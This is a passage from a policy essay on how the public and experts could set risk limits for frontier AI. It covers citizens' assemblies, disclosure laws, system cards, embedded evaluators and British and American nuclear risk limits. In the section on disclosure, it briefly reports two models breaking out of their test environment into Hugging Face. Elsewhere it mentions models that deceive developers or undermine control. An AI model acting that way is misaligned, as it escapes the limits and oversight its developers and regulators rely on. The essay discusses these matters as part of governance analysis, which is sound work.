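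Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users do not represent humanity. She also cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or more individualist than any of those societies. A model with such leanings could distort people's answers while summarising them, and the company that built it would control the process. Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. That analogy is weaker for a technology whose first serious failure might be irreversible. She relies more on the later tiers, in which people would check the models' work.

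Her three questions would not produce a risk level, though. Suppose nearly everyone agrees that AI should never help terrorists make a biological weapon. Taken literally, this rule forbids any model with any chance of doing so, which might rule out every capable model, including ones that help develop vaccines. If the rule means only that the chance must be very small, someone still has to decide what chance is acceptable.

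*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, published by Landemore and Tang in September 2026, came closer to the problem of risk thresholds. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower improvement of AI models and promised independent evaluators access to its systems similar to that of employees. Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise. Landemore and Tang doubted that agreement among executives would be enough, because each company and government fears that a rival won't slow down.

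They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a story from Rousseau used in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Each prefers a share of the stag and would leave only if he expected someone else to. Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 4 to each of two companies, racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If a company thinks the chance that its rival will slow down is q, its expected payoff from slowing down is 4q, so it should slow down only if q is above 75%. Anything that makes each company more confident that the other will slow down therefore makes a joint slowdown more likely.

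Landemore and Tang argue that this confidence requires a way to verify what companies do and a witness all sides trust. Independent evaluators could do the verifying, but they could not reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government, if the labs hired them and they used the labs' own risk thresholds. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments.

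Their objection to the evaluators is sound. An evaluator's honest report that a model is below a developer's threshold will mean little to anyone who thinks the threshold is too high. To solve that problem, an assembly would have to replace the threshold or at least approve it. It would still need the evaluators, because 100 randomly chosen people cannot inspect a model's training.

The comparison with a stag hunt is more doubtful. If racing while a rival slows down is worth 5, perhaps because the winner gains a permanent lead, a company does better by racing even when it is certain its rival will slow down. Reassurance would not help then, and the companies would need an enforceable agreement. It would also be hard to keep a global assembly independent of governments. China has about a sixth of the world's population, so it should supply about a sixth of the members, and organisers could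 hardly recruit them by lot without the Chinese government's permission.

### Would the majority be right?

Supporters of assemblies often claim that an informed group will judge better than a few powerful people. The classic mathematical argument for this comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose that 101 people vote between two answers, that one answer is right, and that each voter independently has a probability p of choosing it. The probability that the majority is right is the sum, for every k from 51 to 101, of

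C(101, k) × p<sup>k</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>101 − k</sup>

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time. A large group therefore magnifies whatever tendency its members have, including a tendency to be wrong.

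Critics can point to public mistakes about vaccines and nuclear power as evidence that the lower figure is realistic. Supporters can answer that assembly members spend days on the evidence, unlike most people who hold those opinions. Both could be right, depending on the question. Members may do better than chance at judging whether a company followed its own policy, but worse than chance when the right answer is counterintuitive.

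Condorcet's result also depends on members judging independently, which assemblies largely give up because everyone hears the same witnesses. Suppose the witnesses are sound three times in four and misleading otherwise, and that each member is right 65% of the time when they are sound and 25% of the time when they are misleading. On average a member is still right 55% of the time, but the majority of 101 is now right only about 75% of the time. Enlarging the assembly to 10,000 people would not help, because the majority would still go wrong whenever the witnesses misled it.

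The theorem also assumes that the question has a right answer, as the question of whether a test measured a model's full abilities does. There may be no right answer to whether a new cancer treatment is worth a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and in that case nobody can say how often voters get it right.

The same arithmetic still shows how well an assembly represents everyone else. Suppose 55% of adults would favour the stricter of two limits after attending such an assembly. A random group of 101 would have an 84% chance of producing a majority for it. For a group of 41, which is closer to the size of real assemblies, the chance is about 74%, so roughly one such group in four would give the opposite answer. If 70% of adults would favour the stricter limit, even the smaller group would produce a majority for it more than 99% of the time. An assembly of 40 is therefore a good guide to what adults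 would favour only when the majority is large, even before allowing for the people who decline the invitation.

### Who picks the witnesses?

Because members start with little technical knowledge, whoever chooses the witnesses has considerable influence over the result. In Switzerland, the main speaker was Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, which organised the assembly and helped pay for it. The members later proposed long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL among the possible recipients. On average, they also viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the start.

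None of this shows that Salathé misled anyone, since people may become less afraid of a technology when they understand it better. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they had only just learned about the subject, so they were badly placed to notice anything their teacher left out.

The Snohomish organisers faced the opposite problem. The county executive kept staff away from the assembly to protect its independence, and several members complained that they could not question the people whose work they were writing rules for. One member, Jessica Rhodes, also said that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote recommendations on these effects in their own time, and the organisers eventually accepted these as an appendix.

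An assembly on frontier AI would find both problems harder. The people who know most about an unreleased model usually work for the company that wants to sell it. Members would lack important evidence without them, but relying on them would give the company strong influence over the limit on its own product. Outside experts would not solve this either, because safety researchers and people in industry disagree widely about catastrophic risk.

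Organisers could let opposing sides each choose some of the witnesses and let assembly members call others. They could also run two assemblies at once with different witnesses. If both chose similar limits, critics could not easily attribute the result to the witnesses. If one accepted a risk 100 times as high as the other, the results would reflect the witnesses' influence more than the public's values.

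### The people who were not in the room

The philosopher Cristina Lafont accepts that assemblies can reach thoughtful conclusions, but she objects to giving them the power to decide. She argues that citizens who did not attend would have to defer blindly to those who did, without having heard the evidence that persuaded them or being able to vote them out.

Supporters often reply that the members are people like everyone else. Lafont answers that they resemble everyone else when they arrive, but deliberation is supposed to change their minds. A woman who opposes any catastrophic risk from AI may learn that an assembly has accepted a 0.1% chance. She can't tell whether the evidence would have persuaded her or left her in the minority. Although experts know more than the assembly's members, obeying the assembly is, for her, much like obeying a panel of experts.

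This objection seems right against a binding assembly that nobody else can overrule, but it has less force against one that only advises. Lafont thinks assemblies can be valuable when they start a wider debate or challenge a decision officials have already made. A referendum can also return the decision to all voters. In Ireland, an assembly recommended liberalising the law on abortion, and in 2018 about two thirds of voters approved the constitutional change that allowed it. But most Irish voters already knew a good deal about abortion, while few voters anywhere know much about AI safety tests.

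Some political scientists worry instead that assemblies take too much of the politics out of democracy. Parties, unions and campaigns bring together people with shared interests, who bargain with their opponents year after year. The losers keep to the bargain partly because they expect to win something later. But an assembly disbands after its last weekend, and no organised group has to defend what its members agreed.

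Longer bargaining helped settle how donated kidneys are allocated in the United States. Doctors, patients and donor families argued for about a decade over how the algorithm that decides who is offered a kidney should weigh factors such as age. Not everyone liked the outcome, but most of those involved could accept it. AI policy decisions can't each take a decade, and nearly everyone is at risk from a catastrophe, a group much harder to organise than kidney patients. AI developers are already well organised and could keep lobbying against a strict limit after the assembly that set it had dissolved, so the limit would probably last only if a political party or a campaign took it up.

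### How an assembly could choose a limit

An assembly could set a risk level if its organisers asked a narrow enough question. Asking what level of AI risk is acceptable would be too vague, because the answer depends on the harm, the benefit and the alternatives. The organisers might instead ask for the highest acceptable yearly chance that AI models contribute to an attack killing 1,000 people, and offer limits of one in 100, one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. These limits correspond to an average of ten deaths a year, one death a year, one death every ten years and one death every 100 years. Witnesses would explain which medical advances and other benefits each limit would probably delay or prevent, and how uncertain those estimates were.

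The limit would then depend on the voting rule. Suppose that 40 members split evenly, with ten choosing each of the four limits as the highest risk they would tolerate. All 40 would support a limit at least as strict as one in 100, and 30 would support one at least as strict as one in 1,000. Under Snohomish County's 80% rule, the stricter limit would fail with 75% support, leaving a limit of one in 100. Under a simple majority rule, it would pass. Because the rule alone would change the limit tenfold, organisers should choose it before anyone knows how members will vote.

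Members might also struggle with numbers this small. Several days of discussion might reduce the neglect of probability that Sunstein described, but Zhang's assembly did not test this. Organisers could give some groups the limits as percentages and others as expected deaths, to check whether the wording changed the answers.

An assembly would not have to examine each new model. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes confining assemblies to a few tasks, such as setting limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency. Members could also say what officials should do when experts cannot agree whether a model is within the risk limit.

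## Can disclosure narrow the expertise gap?

Members of a citizens' assembly can question witnesses for days, but everyone else has to judge an AI model from what its developer publishes and from other people's assessments. More disclosure would help non-experts answer some questions, such as whether a company kept its promises. How much it would help them judge a model's danger depends on what kept them from doing so before.

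A non-expert judging an AI model's risks may lack facts that only the developer holds, such as how often the model gave dangerous help in tests. Or she may have the facts but lack the skill to interpret them or the time to read them. If a system card runs to 200 pages and she reads a page in two minutes, one card takes her nearly seven hours. If five developers each release four models a year with cards of that length, reading them all takes more than three working weeks a year. Publishing a test result gives everyone access to it at once, but it doesn't give them the skill to interpret it, and it adds to the reading.

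Most people will therefore depend on journalists, academics, regulators and campaign groups to read the documents for them. Stelling and colleagues' ratings, for example, reduce twelve safety frameworks to a table that anyone can read in a minute. Readers then have to decide whether to trust the raters, which is easier than judging a model. They can check who pays the raters, whether the raters' earlier warnings came true, and whether other reviewers agree. Comparing reviewers works only if several of them can see the same evidence, so it can be worth publishing a document even if hardly any citizens read it.

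### What developers must disclose

Most Americans want companies to publish their safety test results, and California already requires summaries of some of them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act copies much of that text (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

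The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | The safety framework, and a report on each new model that summarises risk assessments and their results | The same | Summaries of the framework and the model report, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
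| What only officials get | Summaries of risks from in-house use; incident reports | The same | The full model report; incident reports |
| When the model report is due | By the day of release | By the day of release | By the day of release, or up to 15 working days later if an interim report arrives on time |
| When incident reports are due | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
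| What the developer may leave out | From public documents: trade secrets and details that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | From the full report: only what national security law requires. From public summaries: sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

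A developer can meet the American requirements for a model report with its system card. Neither state sets a minimum level of detail for the summaries or requires a numerical estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Both define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The legislatures thus set the severity threshold but left each company to decide what probability is "material". A California State Assembly committee analysis called California's bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency for safety and accountability.

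The European code calls for much more of what a citizen would want to know. The full model report must contain a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and an account of how the company decided to proceed. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's answers from each relevant test. But the full report goes to the Commission's AI Office, and even for the more routine technical documentation, the code only recommends public release, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Citizens therefore have to trust the officials who receive the facts and can hire experts to interpret them.

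Officials do not always learn of incidents before the public does, either. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect only on 2 August, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act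 Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Californians might never learn of such a break-in through SB 53. The law covers incidents in which someone is killed or injured in certain ways, a catastrophic risk materialises, or a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not qualify. If it did, the report would be exempt from the state's public records law, and the public would see only anonymised annual totals, starting in 2027. Legislators also dropped a provision that would have made companies publish their risk assessments for models used in-house.

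### One claim in a system card

Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2, the point at which a model could replace scarce experts on novel biological and chemical weapons. This claim is a good test of what readers can check. The evidence in the system card included graders' feasibility scores and time estimates for reports written with the model, and the bacteriophage exercise in which 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model.

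A lay reader can see that the definition of CB-2 doesn't mention a score, that Anthropic revised the threshold during the summer, and that the results are mixed, with more time saved but feasibility scores still low. She may also notice that 16 people is a small group, and that they were guessing how they would have done without help. She can conclude that Anthropic made a judgement call, but she can't tell whether it was the right one.

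An outside specialist can learn more from the disclosure. A statistician would calculate that 13 out of 16 is compatible with a true share of about 54% to 96% among similar participants. A biologist could say how much an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria reveals about work on viruses that infect people. Specialists at organisations that Anthropic has verified can use Mythos 5.2 and might repeat parts of the exercise.

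Specialists have more trouble comparing the claim with a rival's. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the three largest developers' policies on cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold describes what a model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm the model would be expected to cause. One model could cross the first without crossing the second. Anthropic's policy has had no threshold for cyberattacks since February 2026. "Below our threshold" can therefore mean different things in different system cards. Anterola and colleagues add that companies often rely on private tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

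Neither reader can check some parts of the CB-2 claim from the card. Nobody can confirm the feasibility scores without reading the graded reports, and a report that deserved a high score would be too dangerous to publish. Outsiders also cannot tell whether Anthropic's testers got the model to perform at its best, or what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

For these parts the public has to rely on the honesty of Anthropic's staff and on the law. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to have to make the fuller disclosures, so the fine alone is unlikely to keep a company honest. The law's protection for whistleblowers may matter more. A developer may not punish an employee who works on these risks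 for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public, but this protection does not cover reports to journalists.

### What evaluators inside the company can tell the public

Since October 2026, a few outsiders have been able to see more than Anthropic publishes. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR would instead examine the evidence and publish its reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*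 (2026).

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely published its main conclusions about the risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. It also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table helps the public judge how much is missing, which readers of an ordinary system card can't do because they don't get such a table.

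Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could "accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information may well be good for safety, but it is also good for Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which reason decided a particular case. Even full publication would not have settled the matter for a lay reader. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it.

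OpenAI followed on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people for four months to look for signs, during training and in-house use as well as in tests, that models undermine attempts to control them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had already argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

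In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The answer would be more directly useful to readers of system cards, because if the tests miss a lot, readers will know to discount every clean result that relies on them.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the access much more restrictive than the "employee level" Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of the groups chosen but made the same complaint. Apollo Research did get OpenAI to agree that it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, an evaluator could put its name to a reassuring result and be unable to disclose that the company had kept it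 from seeing the worst evidence.

### Does information change people's judgement?

All this assumes that people judge differently once they know more. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book that predicts human extinction from advanced AI. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with him, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event and report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

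Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming companies went largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but 61% did not change their answer. The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
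|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most, which suggests that an hour of argument can change lay opinion. But the event did not bring them closer to the self-described experts. Before the event, estimates did not differ significantly by how familiar people were with the topic. Afterwards, people who knew less tended to give higher estimates, so the event opened a gap. The expert row covers only ten people, two of whom changed their answer, so the pattern among experts could easily be chance.

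Newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares take the link between changed estimates and rising confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. An audience misled by a skilled speaker would probably show the same pattern. The study had no comparison group, and nobody knows the correct answer, so the results cannot show whether anyone's judgement improved. The speaker was also one of the researchers, and some people may have felt they ought to report more worry after listening to him. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and nearly half of the 89 had already heard a great deal about the subject or considered themselves experts.

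Written information can have much less effect. When Severin Field gave AI professionals a short passage about AI risk, their opinions hardly changed. People also often don't read what they are given. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and nearly all missed a clause in the terms of service requiring them to give up their first-born child.

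A well-designed summary can do far better, at least in medicine. In 2009 Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published two randomised trials of a "drug facts box", a one-page table showing what happened to people who took a drug and to people who did not. Everyone in the trials saw real drug advertisements, but half the participants saw the box in place of the usual small print. In the first trial, 68% of people with the box said they would take the more effective of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those without it. In the second, 72% of people with the box correctly stated how much a cholesterol drug reduced risk, compared with 9% of those without it.

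Unlike the Harvard study, these trials asked questions with right answers, so they show that the box made people better informed. The box worked because earlier clinical trials had counted how many patients each drug helped or harmed. No such count exists for catastrophic risk from AI, and a developer that printed a guess in the same kind of table could make it look like a measurement.

### O'Neill on transparency and trust

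The philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures whether more transparency makes people trust institutions. Transparency removes secrecy, but she thought deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and a company can mislead people with public documents. Large amounts of unsorted information may only confuse readers. People who know their writing will be public may also choose vaguer words.

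O'Neill wants people to trust those who deserve it and refuse to trust those who don't, rather than simply to trust more. To do that, they need statements they can understand and test, for instance by asking questions or tracing a claim to its source. If they can't follow the information companies publish, they can't use it to tell an honest company from a dishonest one. They may trust both because both publish so much, or neither because they can't make sense of what either publishes.

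The safety frameworks partly support her worry about vague words. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to important steps, including a pause in development. Companies may have chosen this wording because they were unsure what they would need to do, but it still prevents outsiders from predicting what a company will do or determining afterwards whether it kept its word. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British nonprofit, similarly warns that poorly designed transparency rules can create a false sense of security.

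Her argument counts less against documents written for specialists. A citizen who could not follow METR's evidence can still learn that METR disagreed with a developer, and ask why. The citizen needs to understand the disagreement and each side's interests, which is much easier than understanding the tests. But if every intermediary depends on the same company for access, the citizen may never hear of a disagreement.

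### Secrets, selection and volume

Developers have good reason to withhold a prompt that defeats a safeguard or the steps of a dangerous procedure, but they can usually do so without hiding the result. A developer could write, "The model completed four of the six steps, and we are withholding which ones." This would give the public some information and an attacker little help. American law requires developers to describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as safety and secrecy allow. The trade secret exemption is harder to police, because nearly anything about how a company tests its models could help a competitor.

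Selective reporting can mislead even when every published sentence is true. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of looking safe on any one test, and its developer runs ten independent tests. The chance that the model looks safe on at least one is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%, so a developer free to choose which test to feature will usually have a reassuring one. The developer can remove the suspicion that it picked favorable results by publishing its list of tests before running them and then reporting them all.

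Random samples of a model's answers, like those in the European code, also make it harder for developers to show only favorable ones, but five samples are too few to reveal rare failures reliably. If 10% of a model's answers contain dangerous help, there is a 59% chance that five random answers will include none of it. With 50 answers, the chance falls to about 0.5%. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, but the public cannot.

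A company that responded to these problems by publishing everything would make the volume of material even harder to manage, and few people would find a damaging result on page 170. Shorter documents give the company more control over what people notice. Developers could do both, publishing a long record for specialists and a short summary for everyone else, with each sentence of the summary linked to its evidence. Someone outside the company, such as a regulator or an embedded evaluator, could then confirm that the summary matched the record.

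### A disclosure written for public judgement

Such a summary would start with the decision. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic might have written that it released the model because it judged that the model could not replace scarce weapons experts, and named the result that would have changed its decision. The summary would list what had changed since the previous model, including any change to the threshold. It would also include which dangers nobody had tested for, what the company had left out and why, and whether any outside evaluator or member of its own safety staff disagreed.

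The hardest part is the size of the risk. Anterola and colleagues propose a calculation that a patient lay reader could follow. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and by the harm a successful attempt causes. They do this with and without the AI model and take the difference.

Suppose criminals attack hospitals' computers 1,000 times a year, 2% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The yearly cost is $100 million. If a new model raised the number of attacks to 1,200 and the success rate to 3%, the yearly cost would rise to $180 million, so the model would add $80 million. If restricting the model to verified customers cut that added cost to a quarter, it would be $20 million.

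When the steps are laid out, people can dispute particular numbers. A security specialist might think 3% is too low, and a hospital manager might know that an attack costs more than $5 million. Someone who accepts all the figures can still judge, without technical training, whether the model's benefits are worth $20 million a year in damage to hospitals. She could also use the steps to see how the total changes if one of the guesses is wrong.

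Anterola and colleagues stress that their figures for cyberattacks are illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any figure. An honest summary would admit this with a statement such as "We do not know within a factor of 100." Most people can understand that, and it might worry them more than any estimate. A company has an obvious reason to leave it out, so a regulator would probably have to require it to give a range and explain the range's width.

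Regulators could also test the summaries before requiring them, as the researchers did with the drug facts box. They could give one group of residents an ordinary system card and another the summary, then ask both groups what the developer had claimed, how sure it was and what it had left out. If the second group did no better, the summary would need rewriting. The test should include a model that the developer ought to have held back, because a summary that reassures people about every model would be worse than none.

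## How could the decision be divided between publics and experts?

A common compromise for deciding whether to release an AI model would let the public set the acceptable level of risk and have experts judge whether the model meets it. Regulators of chemicals and nuclear power have tried versions of this since the 1980s and found that the experts' work keeps influencing the acceptable level.

### Citizens choose the aims

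The political philosopher Thomas Christiano developed the theory behind this compromise in *The Rule of the Many* (1996) and later work. He argues that citizens are in charge of their society if they choose its basic aims, including how to trade one off against another, and if officials and experts faithfully find ways to achieve those aims. A taxi passenger who gives the driver a destination and says she would rather be late than take the motorway controls the journey without knowing the route. With AI, citizens would decide how much danger to accept for faster medical research, and experts would work out which tests and safeguards keep the danger within that limit.

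Non-experts may be unable to tell whether experts are serving them well, just as a passenger who doesn't know the city can't tell whether the driver is taking a longer route to raise the fare. Christiano's response, in a 2012 essay on experts and citizens, relies partly on people whose knowledge overlaps. For example, a legislator's adviser may understand enough economics to question an economist, and the legislator may understand enough to question the adviser. Christiano also wants politicians to choose only among theories that a significant share of experts take seriously.

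The filter would not exclude much in AI policy. Researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary so much that a legislature could find a qualified expert to support almost any limit. Some means of reducing risk also matter in their own right. Reading every user's conversations might be the most effective way to prevent attacks, but citizens who vote for fewer attacks are not also agreeing to surveillance, so they would need a say over that too.

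### Why the separation leaked

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, considered a similar division in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). Critics suspected that agencies adjusted their science to justify rules they had already chosen, and some wanted a separate body to do the science. The Council's committee divided risk assessment into four steps, which determine whether a substance causes harm, how the harm varies with the dose, how much of the substance people encounter, and how large the resulting risk is. It used the term "risk management" for deciding what to do about the risk in view of costs and politics.

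In its 1983 report, the committee told agencies to keep risk assessment and risk management distinct, so that readers could tell a scientific finding from a policy. But it advised against moving them into separate organisations, because assessors need to know what decision their work is for. It also acknowledged that assessors make policy choices whenever the science doesn't settle a question, such as whether to count benign tumours as evidence of cancer. It wanted agencies to write down their standard assumptions in advance, so that nobody could pick a convenient one for a particular chemical. The committee therefore did not promise the clean separation that people often associate with its report.

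In *Understanding Risk* (1996), a later committee of the Council went further and recommended combining analysis with deliberation throughout the process, starting when an agency decides which harms to study. The people affected would help define the problem, scientists would analyse it, and the results would inform further discussion. The committee had seen technically sound assessments fail to settle disputes because they did not address the questions that the people affected were asking, a problem that a clearer summary at the end could not fix.

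Suppose an agency spends a year estimating how many deaths a model would cause by helping criminals attack hospitals' computers. Patients then complain that it ignored postponed operations, which are far more common than deaths. If patients had taken part from the start, the agency could have estimated both. But every round of discussion takes time and gives organised interests another opportunity to influence the result. An AI developer can send staff to 20 meetings, while most patients can't attend that many. The 1996 committee recommended matching the effort to the decision, but somebody still has to judge how much discussion each decision needs.

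### Britain's nuclear limits

British nuclear regulation is a useful precedent because the regulator has published numbers for tolerable risk. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the safety regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He thought that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that people had too little information to form an opinion. In response, the Health and Safety Executive published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992.

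The revised document gives 1 in 10,000 per year as the highest tolerable risk of death to any member of the public from a single large industrial plant. Below 1 in 1,000,000 per year, the risk is "broadly acceptable" and regulators need not ask for improvements. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate. The Executive called risks in this middle band tolerable rather than acceptable, because people put up with them for a benefit but still expect someone to keep reducing them.

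Both figures are one person's annual chance of being killed by a plant, but Ziosi and colleagues give them "per plant-year", which is easy to misread as the chance that a plant kills anybody. If 20,000 people lived near a plant, an average of two would die from it every year if they all faced the maximum risk, and one every 50 years if they all faced the broadly acceptable level. The Executive expected most people near a new nuclear station to be at or near the lower figure.

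The Executive's officials derived the figures from risks that people already ran. About 1 in 1,000 per year was the most that large groups of workers ordinarily accepted, so the officials set the public's maximum ten times lower, at about 1 in 10,000. That happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The broadly acceptable level was close to the risk of electrocution at home. This is much like Starr's method of inferring acceptable risk from behaviour, and the result likewise depends on which risks are chosen for comparison. Using the risk of death by lightning, 1 in 10 million, would have given a maximum 1,000 times stricter than the traffic figure.

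The consultation was small. The Executive published the first version in February 1988, and people had until 6 May to comment, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament's proceedings. According to a later entry, 24 organisations and individuals commented. An advisory committee on nuclear safety also gave its view.

A public inquiry into another proposed station, Hinkley Point C, then examined the document much more closely. Michael Barnes, the lawyer who led the inquiry, proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year for members of the public. The Health and Safety Executive kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for industry in general but adopted Barnes's figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations. The inquiry did change the standard, but officials decided how far to change it.

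The law also separated general policy from individual decisions. A commission representing employers, workers, local authorities and the public oversaw the Executive, but could not tell it whether to license a particular plant. Ministers could give the Executive specific directions and answered to Parliament for nuclear safety. The Executive wrote that weighing the benefits of nuclear power against its risks was a matter for "Parliament and the public".

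Experts keep considerable discretion over nuclear risk even when limits are published. Operators make the first estimate of that risk. For example, EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results* compares the calculated risks of a reactor design with the regulator's numerical targets. The current regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, has issued a consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). Under this draft, operators must still produce a safety case, and inspectors judge whether the case is adequate. Inspectors should look for an overall balance of safety instead of applying each principle rigidly.

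The British limits would need changes before they could apply to AI. If a model exposed all eight billion people to a 1 in 1,000,000 yearly risk of death, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year. A limit on each person's risk also does not account for whether people die separately or together. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of human extinction would give each person a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which is the British maximum.

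The Executive knew that limiting individual risk was not enough, and considered large accidents separately. It compared them with flooding at the Thames Barrier, which was designed to keep the chance of a flood overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 per year. The Executive suggested that this was perhaps the most risk society would tolerate for a major disaster it had little choice about, and that people might reasonably demand less risk from nuclear power, which they could refuse. The 1988 version had also proposed a limit of one considerable accident in 10,000 years for a whole programme of reactors. The 1992 version instead applied a limit to each plant, partly because the government would approve stations one at a time. A limit on each plant lets the total risk grow with the number of plants, and a limit on each AI model would likewise let it grow with the number of models.

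### The American safety goals

In 1954, Congress told the US nuclear regulator to provide "adequate protection" and left it to decide what that meant. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island increased the pressure for a clearer answer. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025, says the commission's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed the first set of trial goals in 1980. The history describes setting such criteria as a "predominantly social and political task", but technical advisers drafted the trial goals.

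The committee made some plainly ethical choices. It wanted to give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 1,000 people would then count as about 4,000 deaths. It also proposed spending up to $1 million to prevent a delayed death from cancer and $5 million to prevent an early death. Industry groups proposed their own figures, as did Starr, who by then worked for the electricity industry's research institute.

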